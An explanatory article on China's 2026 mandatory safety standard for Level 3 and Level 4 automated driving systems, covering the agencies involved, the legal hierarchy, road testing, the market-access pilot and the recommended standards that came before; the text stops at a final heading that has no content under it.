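# China's 2026 mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving and its place in the regulation of intelligent connected vehicles

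## What is the new standard, and who regulates automated vehicles in China?

GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory national standard written specifically for automated driving systems at Level 3 and Level 4. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that, at these levels, performs the whole task of driving in some conditions. Chinese regulators classify vehicles with such systems as intelligent connected vehicles (ICVs), a broader category of vehicles that have network connections and driver-assistance or automated-driving functions. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026), a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, gives the standard's official English title as "Intelligent and connected vehicle – Safety requirements for automated driving system".

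The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approved and issued the standard on 30 July 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which had organised the drafting since 2025, announced it on 4 August. *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), on the Chinese legal-news site 法治网, carries the full announcement. News reports tend to mix up these dates. *SAMR & SAC Released Mandatory National Standard Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026), from the American trade office USITO, gives 4 August as the release date, but that is the date of the press notice. The final text was public by 1 September, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. As of December 2026, it is final but not yet binding, and the recommended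 standard it will replace, GB/T 44721-2024, is still current.

The standard covers passenger vehicles (category M) and goods vehicles (category N) that have a Level 3 or Level 4 system. These include family cars, buses, and light, medium and heavy trucks. The standard sets duties for manufacturers, requirements for how the system drives and interacts with its user, and inspection methods.

The new standard does not cover automated parking. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists a separate mandatory standard for parking systems, which MIIT has in draft, open for comment until 19 December 2026 and with a proposed effective date of 1 January 2028. The compiler of this online guide used language models and warns that it is not authoritative. Level 2 driver assistance also has its own mandatory standard, which applies from 1 January 2027 according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China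 issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Small delivery and sweeping vehicles with no driver's cab are another separate class, and several cities have written special rules for them.

### The levels of automation

The levels are defined in another standard, GB/T 40429-2021, which took effect on 1 March 2022. Before that, the Chinese industry relied on the scale of SAE International, an engineering society. Carmakers stretched that scale in their advertising with labels such as "L2.5", "quasi-L3" and "L2.9", according to CnEVPost's *China's definition of driving automation levels comes into effect* (2022). The Chinese scale broadly matches the SAE one and has no intermediate levels.

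The classification is based on the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, observing the road and responding to it, but not choosing the destination. The table follows the English translation of the standard *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (Standardization Administration of PRC, 2021).

| Level | Name | What the system does | Who acts when it cannot go on |
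|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Emergency assistance | Detects some hazards; no sustained steering or speed control | The driver |
| 1 | Partial driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Combined driver assistance | Steers and controls speed | The driver |
| 3 | Conditionally automated driving | The whole dynamic driving task, within set conditions | A person, on request |
| 4 | Highly automated driving | The whole task, within set conditions | The system |
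| 5 | Fully automated driving | The whole task, wherever a vehicle can be driven | The system |

Ordinary cruise control is not on the scale at all, because it holds a speed without detecting anything on the road.

A Level 2 car on a motorway stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the car in front. The person behind the wheel may barely need to steer or use the pedals, but must watch the road throughout and correct the system when it makes a mistake. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a lay guide to the SAE terms, offers the workable test that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving.

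A Level 3 system might drive a car in a traffic jam on an urban expressway. The system steers, brakes and watches the traffic, so the person in the driver's seat doesn't have to. When the jam clears and the traffic speeds up beyond what the system can handle, it issues a request to intervene, and the person has to take over. The taxonomy calls this person the fallback-ready user, who becomes the driver again on taking up any part of the driving task. Sun Hang, one of the drafters of GB 44721-2026, told the Xinhua reporter 唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, that a Level 3 user must stay able to take over and respond promptly, while a Level 4 system does not rely on a driver in the vehicle as a fallback.

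A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat is a familiar example of Level 4. If a sensor fails during a trip, the car, rather than a passenger, must respond. It carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a safe state, typically a standstill out of the way of traffic. Under the taxonomy, a Level 4 system may give up control only once the vehicle has reached that state or a driver is driving. GB 44721-2026 also sets rules for minimal risk manoeuvres at Level 3, where they serve as a backup if the person fails to respond.

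Both levels depend on the system's design operating conditions, the conditions under which its makers designed it to work. These include external conditions (roads, traffic, weather, light), known as the operational design domain, and the state of the vehicle and the people in it. Suppose the traffic-jam system is designed for expressways in dry weather, with a driver belted into the seat. Heavy rain would take the car outside its design operating conditions, as would the driver unbuckling and climbing into the back.

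Automation levels apply to individual driving functions rather than to whole cars. Under the taxonomy, one system can have several functions, each with its own level and operating conditions, so the same car may operate at Level 3 in an expressway traffic jam and at Level 2 ten minutes later on a city street. Police at the scene of a crash therefore need to know which function was running, since the badge on the car is of little use.

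### Who decides what

Several agencies regulate automated driving in China. The September 2026 industry plan for intelligent and new-energy vehicles bears the names of nine central bodies, four of which handle most of the work on Level 3 and Level 4.

MIIT regulates vehicles as products. It grants market access, which allows a manufacturer to produce a vehicle type for sale and is China's counterpart to European type approval. It also organised the drafting of GB 44721-2026 through a subcommittee on intelligent and connected vehicles under the national automotive standards committee. SESEC expects MIIT to enforce the standard through type approval, and the ministry said in its announcement that it would next manage market access more strictly.

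SAMR and SAC are responsible for standards in general. SAMR's rules on mandatory national standards, 国家市场监督管理总局's *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), divide the work in Article 9. The ministry responsible for a field proposes a mandatory standard, drafts it, gathers comments and runs the technical review. The standardization authority decides whether to open the project, numbers the standard and notifies other countries. The State Council, China's cabinet, or a body it authorises formally approves the standard. The ministry that wrote GB 44721-2026 is therefore not its named issuer. SAMR also oversees recalls of defective vehicles.

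The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) runs the police and is responsible for vehicle registration, traffic enforcement and crash investigation. It also drafts mandatory standards. One of them, on testing whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules, went out for public comment on 3 September 2026 and is still a draft. The Ministry of Transport (MOT) regulates the commercial transport of passengers and freight, so robotaxi companies must deal with it, though a private owner of a Level 3 car may never have to.

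Cities divide responsibility among their agencies in the same way. Xiamen's industry bureau (厦门市工信局) sets out one such division in Article 3 of a consultation draft, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）*. Under the draft, the industry bureau checks each vehicle against MIIT's published list of approved products, the transport bureau manages trial commercial services, and the traffic police issue temporary plates and handle crashes. The three work through a joint mechanism that also brings in outside experts.

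Some cities go well beyond carrying out national policy. Shenzhen, a special economic zone, has had its own regulations on intelligent connected vehicles since August 2022, covering road testing, market access, registration and liability. Its traffic police register Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles listed in either the national product catalogue or the city's own, but vehicles registered under these rules are for use within Shenzhen. Chongqing's regulations, in force since 1 November 2026, address testing on mountain roads, a local concern, and allow a safety officer to take over a vehicle remotely.

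### Which rules outrank which

Many authorities write rules, and *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* uses the Legislation Law to explain which rules take precedence. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes national laws, which rank below the Constitution. The most relevant here is the Road Traffic Safety Law. A revision of that law with a chapter on automated vehicles had its first reading on 25 August 2026, but it has no binding force until the legislature enacts it.

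Administrative regulations of the State Council come next. Below them are the regulations of local people's congresses, such as those of Shenzhen and Chongqing, and the formal rules of ministries and local governments. A local congress's regulations override the local government's rules. Local regulations must conform to higher law, except that a special economic zone may adapt national provisions within its own territory where the legislature has authorised it. This exception is a large part of why Shenzhen could act early.

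The lowest level consists of the many notices, opinions, trial measures and implementing rules that Chinese lawyers call administrative normative documents. They apply generally and officials follow them every day, but they usually cannot create a new licence, penalty or coercive power. Most of the documents under which automated vehicles have so far driven on Chinese roads are of this kind or close to it. The Xiamen draft, for instance, cites as its basis a trial specification on road testing that MIIT and other ministries issued in 2021. A company that has invested on the basis of such a document has less legal security than one that can rely on a statute.

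A Chinese document's title is a poor guide to its legal rank, which depends on who issued it and by what procedure. For example, the word *banfa* ("measures") can appear in the title of a State Council regulation. It also appears in the titles of SAMR's rules on mandatory standards, which are a formal ministerial rule, and of a 2026 document from Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, which is only an administrative normative document. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court directs judges in applying the law and is not legislation.

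Technical standards get their force from the Standardization Law, which is part of this hierarchy, although the standards themselves are not. Under Article 2 of the Chinese text, 全国人民代表大会常务委员会's *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), mandatory standards must be implemented, and the state encourages the use of recommended ones. The prefix GB marks a mandatory national standard. GB/T, where the T stands for *tuijian* ("recommended"), marks one that a manufacturer may in principle ignore. Industry and local standards can only be recommended, and none of them may set technical requirements below those of a mandatory national standard.

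SAMR's rules allow mandatory standards only to protect health, the safety of life and property, national security and the environment, or to meet the basic needs of economic and social management. Every mandatory standard must also have a designated authority to supervise it, and that authority must be able to act against violations under an existing law, regulation or ministerial rule. Sanctions for violating GB 44721-2026 would therefore come from other rules, most likely those on market access for vehicles.

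The distinction between mandatory (GB) and recommended (GB/T) standards is blurred in practice, because a recommended standard gains legal weight when a binding text relies on it. GB/T 40429-2021 is a recommended standard, but Shenzhen's registration rules use its levels to define which vehicles they cover, so anyone who wants number plates there has to follow its classification. GB 44721-2026 similarly relies on three recommended standards for track, road and simulation testing, which testing bodies are to use when they check a system.

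### Three separate questions

Much of the confusion in reporting on Chinese automated driving comes from running together three questions that different authorities answer under different rules.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) decides whether a vehicle type, rather than an individual car, may be sold. Sun told Tang that a type must also pass a full inspection of its driving system's capabilities before it goes on the market. GB 44721-2026 will be the common minimum standard from 1 July 2027. So far MIIT has worked case by case, and in 2025 it granted two Level 3 models conditional market access.

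A car that MIIT has approved still needs registration, and its automated system may not be allowed to operate on a given road or for a given purpose. Permission can also depend on the city and on whether the owner charges fares. Shenzhen, for example, bars vehicles from school-bus service and from carrying hazardous materials while the automated system is active, unless other laws or regulations provide otherwise.

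Courts decide who is liable when an automated vehicle causes harm, starting from the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law. The Supreme People's Court confirmed this in an opinion of 7 September 2026, which also still allows claims against the producer or seller where a defect in the vehicle caused the crash. Market access approval lets a manufacturer sell a vehicle type, but does not by itself determine who pays when one of those vehicles injures someone.

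## How did automated vehicles get onto Chinese roads before the standard?

For most of the time since 2018, automated vehicles on Chinese roads have been test vehicles. Each carried a temporary plate, and a city had given one company permission to run it on certain streets. In November 2023, MIIT and three other ministries opened a route to market access for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, and the first two models gained access in December 2025. Both the testing and market-access routes are still open.

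### Road testing and demonstration

The first national rules on road tests are dated 3 April 2018. MIIT, MPS and MOT issued them, and the 29 clauses covered test applications, test management, traffic violations and crashes, according to Zheng's *China issues regulations on road tests for Intelligent Connected Vehicles*. Provinces and cities then wrote their own detailed rules.

The three ministries began revising the rules in November 2019. By the time they published a draft, local authorities had issued more than 400 test plates and opened over 2,000 kilometres of road for testing, and test vehicles had driven more than two million kilometres. These figures come from the ministries' drafting note, *《智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理规范（试行）》（征求意见稿）编制说明*. The distance driven averages about 5,000 kilometres per plate, less than many family cars cover in a year. Xinhua Silk Road's January 2021 report on the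 draft gave a higher total for test roads, over 2,800 kilometres, and counted 30 closed test sites in 22 cities.

Some places had moved faster than others. Guangzhou and Changsha allowed tests with nobody in the driver's seat, and Hainan, Changsha and Cangzhou had provisions for motorways. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and several other places had started letting automated vehicles carry people or goods. Baidu, WeRide, Didi, BMW and SAIC had each obtained such permission in at least one place.

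The ministries published revised rules on 27 July 2021, which replaced the 2018 rules on 1 September and gave demonstration applications a national basis. According to SESEC, a road test is a trial of the automated driving function on designated stretches of public road, including motorways. In a demonstration application, the vehicle carries people or goods on such roads. Demonstration comes after testing, so a company cannot begin by carrying passengers.

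A company that wants to test a vehicle largely vouches for its safety itself, by filing a self-declaration with the local authorities that describes the vehicle and the planned tests. It supports the declaration with results from a third-party testing body, and the traffic police then issue a temporary plate. The company must also meet certain conditions. Shantou's, in an annex titled *道路测试与示范应用主体、驾驶人及车辆相关要求*, cover the usual subjects. An applicant must be a legal entity registered in China and able to pay compensation for injury or damage. It must have its own procedure for evaluating the automated functions, and be able to monitor each vehicle remotely in real time and to record, analyse and reconstruct events.

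Several companies may apply together for a demonstration, but at least one of them must be able to run the service, and they must sign an agreement dividing liability for harm. The ministries later built the access pilot around the same kind of partnership.

Local control caused problems for companies working in more than one city. Article 4 of the consultation draft, *智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理规范（试行）（征求意见稿）*, left provinces and cities to write implementing rules to suit local circumstances. Foreign parts makers had complained in their position papers for 2020 and 2021 that safety test standards were not uniform, according to the European Chamber's *Close Door Auto Components Working Group Meeting on ICV regulation in Chinese*. The ministries wanted the revision to unify the tests and have cities recognise one another's results.

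The testing route remains in use. On 6 May 2026, Chongqing issued rules for testing Level 3 and higher vehicles on its motorways, *重庆市智能网联汽车高速公路测试管理细则（试行）*, which cite the 2021 national rules as part of their basis. The 2026 draft from Xiamen's industry and information technology bureau (厦门市工信局) adds "demonstration operation" for commercial services as a third stage after testing and demonstration. None of these stages gives a company the right to sell the vehicle.

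### The exemption in the market-access rules

MIIT's general rules on selling vehicles, *道路机动车辆生产企业及产品准入管理办法* (2018), have been in force since 1 June 2019. A manufacturer may produce and sell a vehicle type only after MIIT has approved both the company and the product. For product approval, Article 6 ordinarily requires that the manufacturer already hold its own approval and that the vehicle meet technical standards on safety, environmental protection, energy saving and theft prevention, as well as any safety conditions that MIIT issues.

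The manufacturer submits inspection reports, and a technical body commissioned by MIIT has experts review the file. MIIT then lists the qualifying products publicly for five working days so that people can object. MIIT must decide within 20 working days of accepting an application and can extend this by ten, not counting the time spent on technical review.

This procedure depends on having standards to check a vehicle against, and there was no mandatory one for automated driving systems. Article 24, however, allows a manufacturer to apply for an exemption from access conditions it cannot meet because it uses new technology, processes or materials. MIIT must assess whether the exemption is necessary and sufficiently justified, then decide whether to grant access based on that assessment and the technical review. If it grants access, it may impose restrictions, such as a period of validity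 or an area of use. The exemption applies only to that applicant and the conditions concerned, and the rest of the vehicle must still meet the ordinary requirements.

MIIT next tried to write access rules specifically for automated vehicles. In April 2021 it published a draft guide for manufacturers of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, *智能网联汽车生产企业及产品准入管理指南（试行）（征求意见稿）*. The draft had ten short articles, with annexes on the capabilities a manufacturer must have, how it must manage safety during development, and the tests the vehicle must undergo.

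MIIT never published that guide in final form. After the consultation, it reworked the draft into a set of opinions, issued in July 2021, that covered intelligent connected vehicles in general, including those with Level 2 driver assistance. MIIT's equipment industry department explained in China Electronics News on 17 August 2021 (*开展准入管理 推动智能网联汽车产业创新发展*) that the ministry had strengthened the parts on data security, cybersecurity and software updates and postponed detailed technical specifications for automated driving.

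The opinions bar manufacturers from adding or updating automated driving functions through a software update without approval, a rule that has had lasting importance. Without it, a manufacturer could gain access for an ordinary Level 2 car and then turn it into a Level 3 car without further inspection.

Yu Qian, one of the industry figures quoted in the same issue of the newspaper, pointed out that a requirement for approval needs a mechanism for granting it. Zhang Zhiwen, an analyst at the Gasgoo research institute who was also quoted, noted that the opinions did not specify the steps for approval or how long it would take, which mattered to carmakers used to sending out updates every two weeks. For more than two years afterwards, manufacturers needed approval for Level 3 systems but had only the general exemption in Article 24, because there was no procedure designed for the purpose.

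### Applying to the access pilot

On 17 November 2023 MIIT, MPS, MOT and the Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development announced a pilot programme under which Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles ready for mass production could first receive conditional market access and then run in limited areas. Caixin Global's *New pilot program aims to speed up commercialization of self driving tech* (2023) presented it as a push to get more such cars on the road. An earlier draft of the notice by MIIT and MPS alone, *关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知（征求意见稿）*, also included the aim of building experience to support later laws and technical standards.

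*《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*, by Duan Zhichao, Wang Yuting, Hu Minzhe and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun (2023), describes how to apply to the pilot programme for intelligent connected vehicles. A manufacturer had to apply in a consortium with an operator, the company that would run the vehicles, and the two had to sign an agreement dividing their responsibilities. In principle, the operator could be a robotaxi company, a ride-hailing platform or a developer of driving software.

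The consortium needed the consent and official seal of the city where the vehicles would run. The provincial industry department then reviewed the application with its counterparts in policing, housing, transport and communications, and recommended it to MIIT. The deadline for the first round was 20 December 2023, about a month after the announcement, but provinces could submit more applications later. The four ministries had experts screen the applications and chose the best.

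A place in the pilot only allowed a manufacturer to start the approval process. The manufacturer then had to draw up a detailed plan for testing and assessing its vehicle and have MIIT and MPS confirm it. It ran the tests under the supervision of provincial and city authorities, while a technical body commissioned by MIIT assessed the plan, the testing and the results. Only a manufacturer that passed could apply for market access. MIIT would then publish any approval with its period of validity, area and other restrictions, the same kinds of limit that Article 24 allows.

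Chongqing issued local rules for the pilot, *重庆市智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点管理办法（试行）*, on 23 December 2023, three days after the first national deadline. An expert committee had five working days for a first check, and a joint task force of six city agencies had another 15 for a full review. The application then went to the city government and on to MIIT. On the form, the consortium had to give the vehicle's design operating conditions, the planned start of mass production and the number of pilot vehicles in each year from 2023 to 2025. It also had to submit a three-year expansion plan and state how many staff it would have per vehicle.

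### What the manufacturer had to show

The detailed requirements are in *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）* (2023), a guide that the four ministries attached to their notice. Much of the guide's section on manufacturers follows the abandoned draft of April 2021, with the same emphasis on safety management and a similar list of tests.

A manufacturer needed a dedicated development organisation for these vehicles, with full-time teams for functional safety, the safety of the intended functionality, cybersecurity and data security, and software updates. Functional safety covers malfunctions, such as a failed steering controller. The safety of the intended functionality covers systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation, such as an undamaged camera that cannot make out a pedestrian against low sun. Much of the difficulty in automated driving comes from the second problem, because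 nobody can list in advance every situation a vehicle will meet. The guide therefore has manufacturers assess both known and unknown hazardous scenarios and keep watching for new ones once the vehicles are on the road.

The vehicle's driving system could switch on only within its design operating conditions and had to keep checking that they still held. While active, it had to perform the whole dynamic driving task, obey traffic law, behave as other road users would expect and recognise its own failures. If the system relied on a person to take over, it had to monitor whether that person was able to do so and give a warning if not. If the person did not respond to a request in time, the system had to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre while still allowing the person to intervene.

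Testing consisted mainly of simulation, track tests and tests on public roads. In simulation, the manufacturer varied the features of a scene within the design operating conditions and covered ordinary, dangerous and edge-case scenarios. It had to show that the simulation was credible by comparing the results with those from the track and the road. A vehicle then had to pass track tests in representative scenarios before it could be tested on public roads of the types its system was designed for. The manufacturer could not change any software or hardware related to automated driving during the tests. Cybersecurity, software updates and data recording were tested separately.

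If the market-access pilot guide did not cover an issue with applications, registration or crashes during these road tests, the 2021 testing rules applied.

### What the operator had to provide

The guide differs most from the 2021 draft in its requirements for operators, because the draft dealt only with manufacturers and products. An operator had to be a legal entity with fixed premises in the city, and if it carried paying passengers or freight, it also needed the usual transport licence. For each vehicle, it had to buy at least five million yuan of crash liability insurance on top of the compulsory policy.

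Pilot vehicles went through the same traffic police registration as any new car, with a factory certificate and proof of purchase tax, whereas test vehicles have temporary plates. But the operator could not transfer or mortgage a pilot vehicle during the pilot, and the vehicle had to carry conspicuous markings to alert other road users.

Local authorities chose and announced the roads and areas. The manufacturer and operator then had to use technical means, such as a geofence, to ensure that the automated function worked only there.

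Each vehicle on the road needed a trained safety officer under contract to the operator. The officer had to have at least three years' driving experience and no record of drink-driving or of bearing equal or greater responsibility for a crash that caused death or serious injury. Repeated recent traffic offences also disqualified a candidate. While the system was driving, the officer had to sit in the driver's seat, watch the vehicle and its surroundings, and take over when the system signalled for a takeover or when conditions were no longer suitable for it.

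This rule is odd given the definitions of Levels 3 and 4, under which nobody has to watch the road while the system drives. In the pilot, a professional did roughly what the driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to do, whether the system was Level 3 or Level 4. The precaution was sensible for a trial, but it denied pilot users the main benefit these systems are meant to provide.

The operator also had to have staff monitor the fleet from a control platform and warn the safety officer if a system failed or a vehicle left its permitted area. Data on safety events went to local and national platforms. After a crash, the manufacturer and operator had two hours to upload video, normally covering at least 15 seconds before the crash to at least five seconds after it. They had three working days to give the police their own report on the crash. The manufacturer also filed monthly and annual reports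 on how its vehicles performed.

MIIT had to approve any update to the automated driving software, and the operator could then decide whether to install it. Cars of the same model could therefore run different versions, so when something went wrong, the authorities could suspend a particular version of a system on a particular model.

The guide set out in some detail when vehicles had to stop running:

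| What happens | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| The system causes three violations since registration, each worth three or more penalty points, or two crashes with equal or greater responsibility | Police may alert the city's lead authority; if it finds a hazard, use of that model and version stops | The manufacturer fixes the fault, reports to MIIT and MPS, and passes an assessment |
| The operator lacks safety officers, withholds data or crash information, modifies vehicles, or uses automated driving for school runs or dangerous goods | The operator suspends its vehicles | City authorities confirm that it has put matters right |
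| The manufacturer or operator neglects cybersecurity or data security | Their pilot pauses | Provincial authorities assess the correction and the ministries confirm it |
| A hazard proves impossible to remove, or the system causes a crash that kills one person or seriously injures three, with main or full responsibility | The consortium leaves the pilot and the manufacturer disables the system | None specified |

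The thresholds for violations and crashes are absolute numbers that don't account for distance driven. Three serious violations could prompt the police to raise concerns about a single car, for which that number would be alarming, or about a fleet of a thousand busy cars, for which it would be a good record. This may not have mattered much while pilot fleets were small.

### Nine consortia and two approvals

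In June 2024 the ministries announced that nine consortia had entered the pilot. Their manufacturers included BYD, Nio, Changan, GAC, SAIC, FAW and the bus maker Yutong. The first approvals came a year and a half later.

On 15 December 2025 MIIT conditionally approved two Level 3 electric cars, Changan's Deepal SL03 and the Arcfox Alpha S from the BAIC group. The Deepal's system may drive at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic on specified expressways in Chongqing, and the Arcfox's at up to 80 km/h on specified expressways in Beijing. Both must stay in a single lane.

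These approvals did not put Level 3 cars on sale to the public, because a private buyer could not meet the pilot guide's terms. Only the consortium's operator may use the vehicles, and every safety officer must work for it under contract.

Progress was slower than the government had planned. According to Duan and colleagues, a strategy issued by 11 ministries in February 2020 set a goal of producing Level 3 vehicles at scale by 2025, with Level 4 in commercial use in particular settings. By the end of 2025 there were two Level 3 models, confined to a few roads in two cities. Some of the delay, however, was built into the programme, because each manufacturer had to agree a test plan with two ministries and carry it out before it could apply for access.

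When MIIT announced the mandatory standard in August 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) cited the two approvals of 2025 as an early step towards wider use. The government's industry plan of September 2026 calls for the "orderly advancement" of market access and on-road operation, as translated in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, and aims for large-scale use of automated vehicles by 2030. The plan is a policy statement and does not itself grant access to any vehicle.

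### What the standard took from the pilot

Several of the pilot's requirements for manufacturers and vehicles also appear in GB 44721-2026. Cheng lists safety management throughout a vehicle's life, from design to use on the road, and testing by simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. Both the pilot and the standard require a Level 3 system to monitor whether the driver is ready and able to take over, and manufacturers to explain the system's limits to users. The pilot guide required this explanation in the manual, and the standard adds websites and displays inside the vehicle.

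The conditions for operators on insurance cover, permitted roads and the employment of safety officers concern how people use a vehicle. They belong in a different kind of rule from a standard for the design and inspection of driving systems.

The pilot had no common safety test for all manufacturers. Its guide often uses words such as "reasonable" and "sufficient" but gives few figures for how well a vehicle must drive. For example, it requires road tests to take account of distance, duration, the system's responses and the test staff's interventions, but does not say how many kilometres are enough or how many interventions are too many. Each manufacturer set its own criteria for acceptable risk and drew up its own test plan, and the ministries judged each plan separately.

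This approach made sense at first. A system that drives in traffic jams at 50 km/h needs different tests from one that drives at 80 km/h, and regulators who had never approved either could learn from the manufacturers' proposals. But a newcomer could not tell from the guide what it would take to pass. Besides a safe vehicle, an applicant needed a willing city, a suitable operator and a place among the consortia that the ministries judged best.

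Duan and colleagues also raised two questions that the pilot documents left open: how the pilot would connect with the demonstrations and commercial services already running under the testing rules, and what would happen to a vehicle when any time limit on its approval expired. The second question is important to a company deciding whether to build a production line.

The pilot was also a poor test of how Level 3 works with ordinary drivers. The hardest moment for such a system comes when a driver who has been reading messages or is half asleep has to take over. The safety officers were experienced, trained and under orders to keep watching the road, so a good record with them would be little evidence of how quickly a tired commuter would do so.

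## Why was a recommended standard replaced by a mandatory one?

The access pilot had no common safety test, although China was developing technical standards for automated driving at the same time. Between 2022 and early 2026, the standards authorities issued recommended standards on track tests, road tests, general requirements, design operating conditions and simulation. Manufacturers were free to ignore them, and the central one, GB/T 44721-2024, let those that followed it choose their own tests. MIIT began work on a mandatory replacement for that standard in 2025.

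Most of the dates in the table come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

| Standard | Subject | Issued | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 41798-2022 | Track tests | 12 October 2022 | Recommended, current |
| GB 44495-2024 | Cybersecurity | 23 August 2024 | Mandatory, in force |
| GB 44496-2024 | Software updates | 23 August 2024 | Mandatory, in force |
| GB/T 44719-2024 | Road tests | 2024 | Recommended, current; amendment in draft |
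| GB/T 44721-2024 | General requirements for automated driving systems | 29 September 2024 | Recommended, current until 1 July 2027 |
| GB/T 45312-2025 | Design operating conditions | 28 February 2025 | Recommended, current |
| GB/T 47025-2026 | Simulation tests | 28 January 2026 | Recommended, current |
| GB 47955-2026 | Level 2 driver assistance | 2026 | Mandatory from 1 January 2027 |
| GB 44721-2026 | Level 3 and Level 4 systems | 30 July 2026 | Mandatory from 1 July 2027 |

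### The plan and the test methods

MIIT and SAC planned much of this work in their July 2023 guide, *国家车联网产业标准体系建设指南（智能网联汽车）（2023版）*. They aimed for more than 100 standards on intelligent connected vehicles by 2025 and more than 140 by 2030. For automated driving, they adopted a "multi-pillar" approach, which combines simulation, track tests and road tests to check a system's basic safety.

In an annex to the guide, the two bodies listed cybersecurity, software updates and the data recorder for automated driving as mandatory standards, and the general requirements for automated driving systems as a recommended one. They marked four recommended items for conversion to mandatory status, including Level 2 driver assistance and emergency braking for passenger cars, but did not mark automated driving. In mid-2023, therefore, they had published a plan for mandatory rules on Level 2 systems but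 not on Level 3 and 4 systems.

The track-test standard already existed. Its scenarios include traffic lights, tunnels, roundabouts, toll stations, roadworks, pedestrians on crossings, and vehicles that cut in or brake hard. A vehicle attempts each applicable test three times and must pass all three. Driving over a solid lane line or using the wrong lights counts as a failure.

This gave testing bodies a common set of tests, but 冯, 王 and colleagues (2024), engineers at a vehicle-testing institute, describe large gaps in them in *GB/T 41798-2022《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶功能场地试验方法及要求》国家标准解读*. The standard calls for concrete or asphalt with good grip, so it has no requirements for gravel, mud, or wet and snowy roads. The target vehicles are ordinary mass-produced cars, bicycles and motorcycles, and there are no obstacles such as the herds of cattle a driver may meet on a village road. Testers do not have to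 record how much distance the vehicle keeps from other road users, so it is hard to tell whether it passed a test narrowly or comfortably. The standard includes a test of handing control to a person, but does not specify when that person must take over or how long that may take. 冯 and colleagues accept that no list of scenarios can be complete, and conclude that passing the tests cannot guarantee that a vehicle will cope with all complex traffic.

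GB/T 44719-2024 added a common method for tests on public roads, where other traffic is unscripted. A first amendment to the method is out for comment, with a proposed start date of 1 July 2027, the day the mandatory standard takes effect.

Testing also depends on knowing which conditions a system is designed for. Two manufacturers might both claim that their systems work "on expressways in good weather" and mean different things. GB/T 45312-2025 provided a shared list of elements and a method for describing design operating conditions, though manufacturers still choose the limits. The September 2025 draft of the Level 2 standard uses the list. A manufacturer must declare whether each of a set of elements belongs to its system's operating conditions, but the system need not be able to recognise all of them.

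The simulation standard, GB/T 47025-2026, came last. It describes how to run simulated tests and how to show that the simulation tools are credible, so that testers can explore more risks than they could encounter on real roads. Like the track and road standards, it sets out a method but does not by itself require anyone to run a test. Its arrival on 28 January 2026 completed the three pillars, and MIIT published its draft mandatory standard 15 days later. The timing was probably deliberate, since the mandatory standard relies on all three methods.

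### What the 2024 standard required

GB/T 44721-2024 was the first national standard on how an automated driving system as a whole should behave. The English translation, Code of China's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), defines such a system as Level 3 or above, so the standard also covered Level 5, which its mandatory successor leaves out.

The general requirements are broad, and several also appear in the pilot guide, such as the duties to obey traffic law and to behave as other road users would expect. Beyond these, the system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. If a collision becomes unavoidable, it must try to limit the harm and must normally stop the vehicle afterwards. It must also avoid disrupting traffic, so it cannot achieve safety by driving very slowly or stopping whenever a situation is unclear.

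Much of the detail concerns the handover at Level 3. A fuller translation, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), sets out the conditions for switching the system on. The driver must be in the driving seat, belted and able to drive. The data recorder must be ready, and no fault or software update can be interfering with the system. Once active, the system must use at least two indicators, such as eye state and head movement, to judge whether the driver could take over, and must give a warning immediately if the driver could not.

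Suppose the car is approaching the end of the expressway section its system is designed for. The system can detect this in advance, so it must request a takeover early enough that it could still stop the car before the boundary if the driver didn't respond. The request begins with a visual signal and either sound or vibration, then later escalates, while the system keeps driving. The system may end the request and begin a minimal risk manoeuvre only after at least ten seconds without a response. At 80 km/h, the car travels about 220 metres in those ten seconds, before it begins to stop.

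Other situations allow less warning. If the system encounters unexpected roadworks, it must issue the request promptly on detecting them. After a severe failure, such as the loss of its core computer, it may skip the request and go straight to the minimal risk manoeuvre. It may do the same in any event for which the manufacturer has declared, with justification, that the driver might not have enough time.

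When the automated system switches off, it must not automatically turn on a driver-assistance function. This is a sensible guard against confusion, because drivers are in more danger if they wrongly believe the car is still steering.

An annex requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, from development to scrapping, to monitor safety-related events, and to carry out regular internal audits of its processes that are independent.

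As a condition for selling cars, however, the text had two serious weaknesses. First, its wording was vague. The system had to check the driver's readiness in a "reasonable" cycle, escalate its requests within a "reasonable" period, and use "reasonable control strategies" for objects it could detect but not identify. Second, it let users choose suitable tests from simulation, track and road. Track tests had to follow GB/T 41798 and road tests GB/T 44719, but only "if carried out", so a manufacturer could leave out one kind of test altogether and still argue that it had followed the standard. For simulation, the text referred only to "relevant national standards", because GB/T 47025 did not yet exist.

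### Mandatory rules on cybersecurity, updates and Level 2

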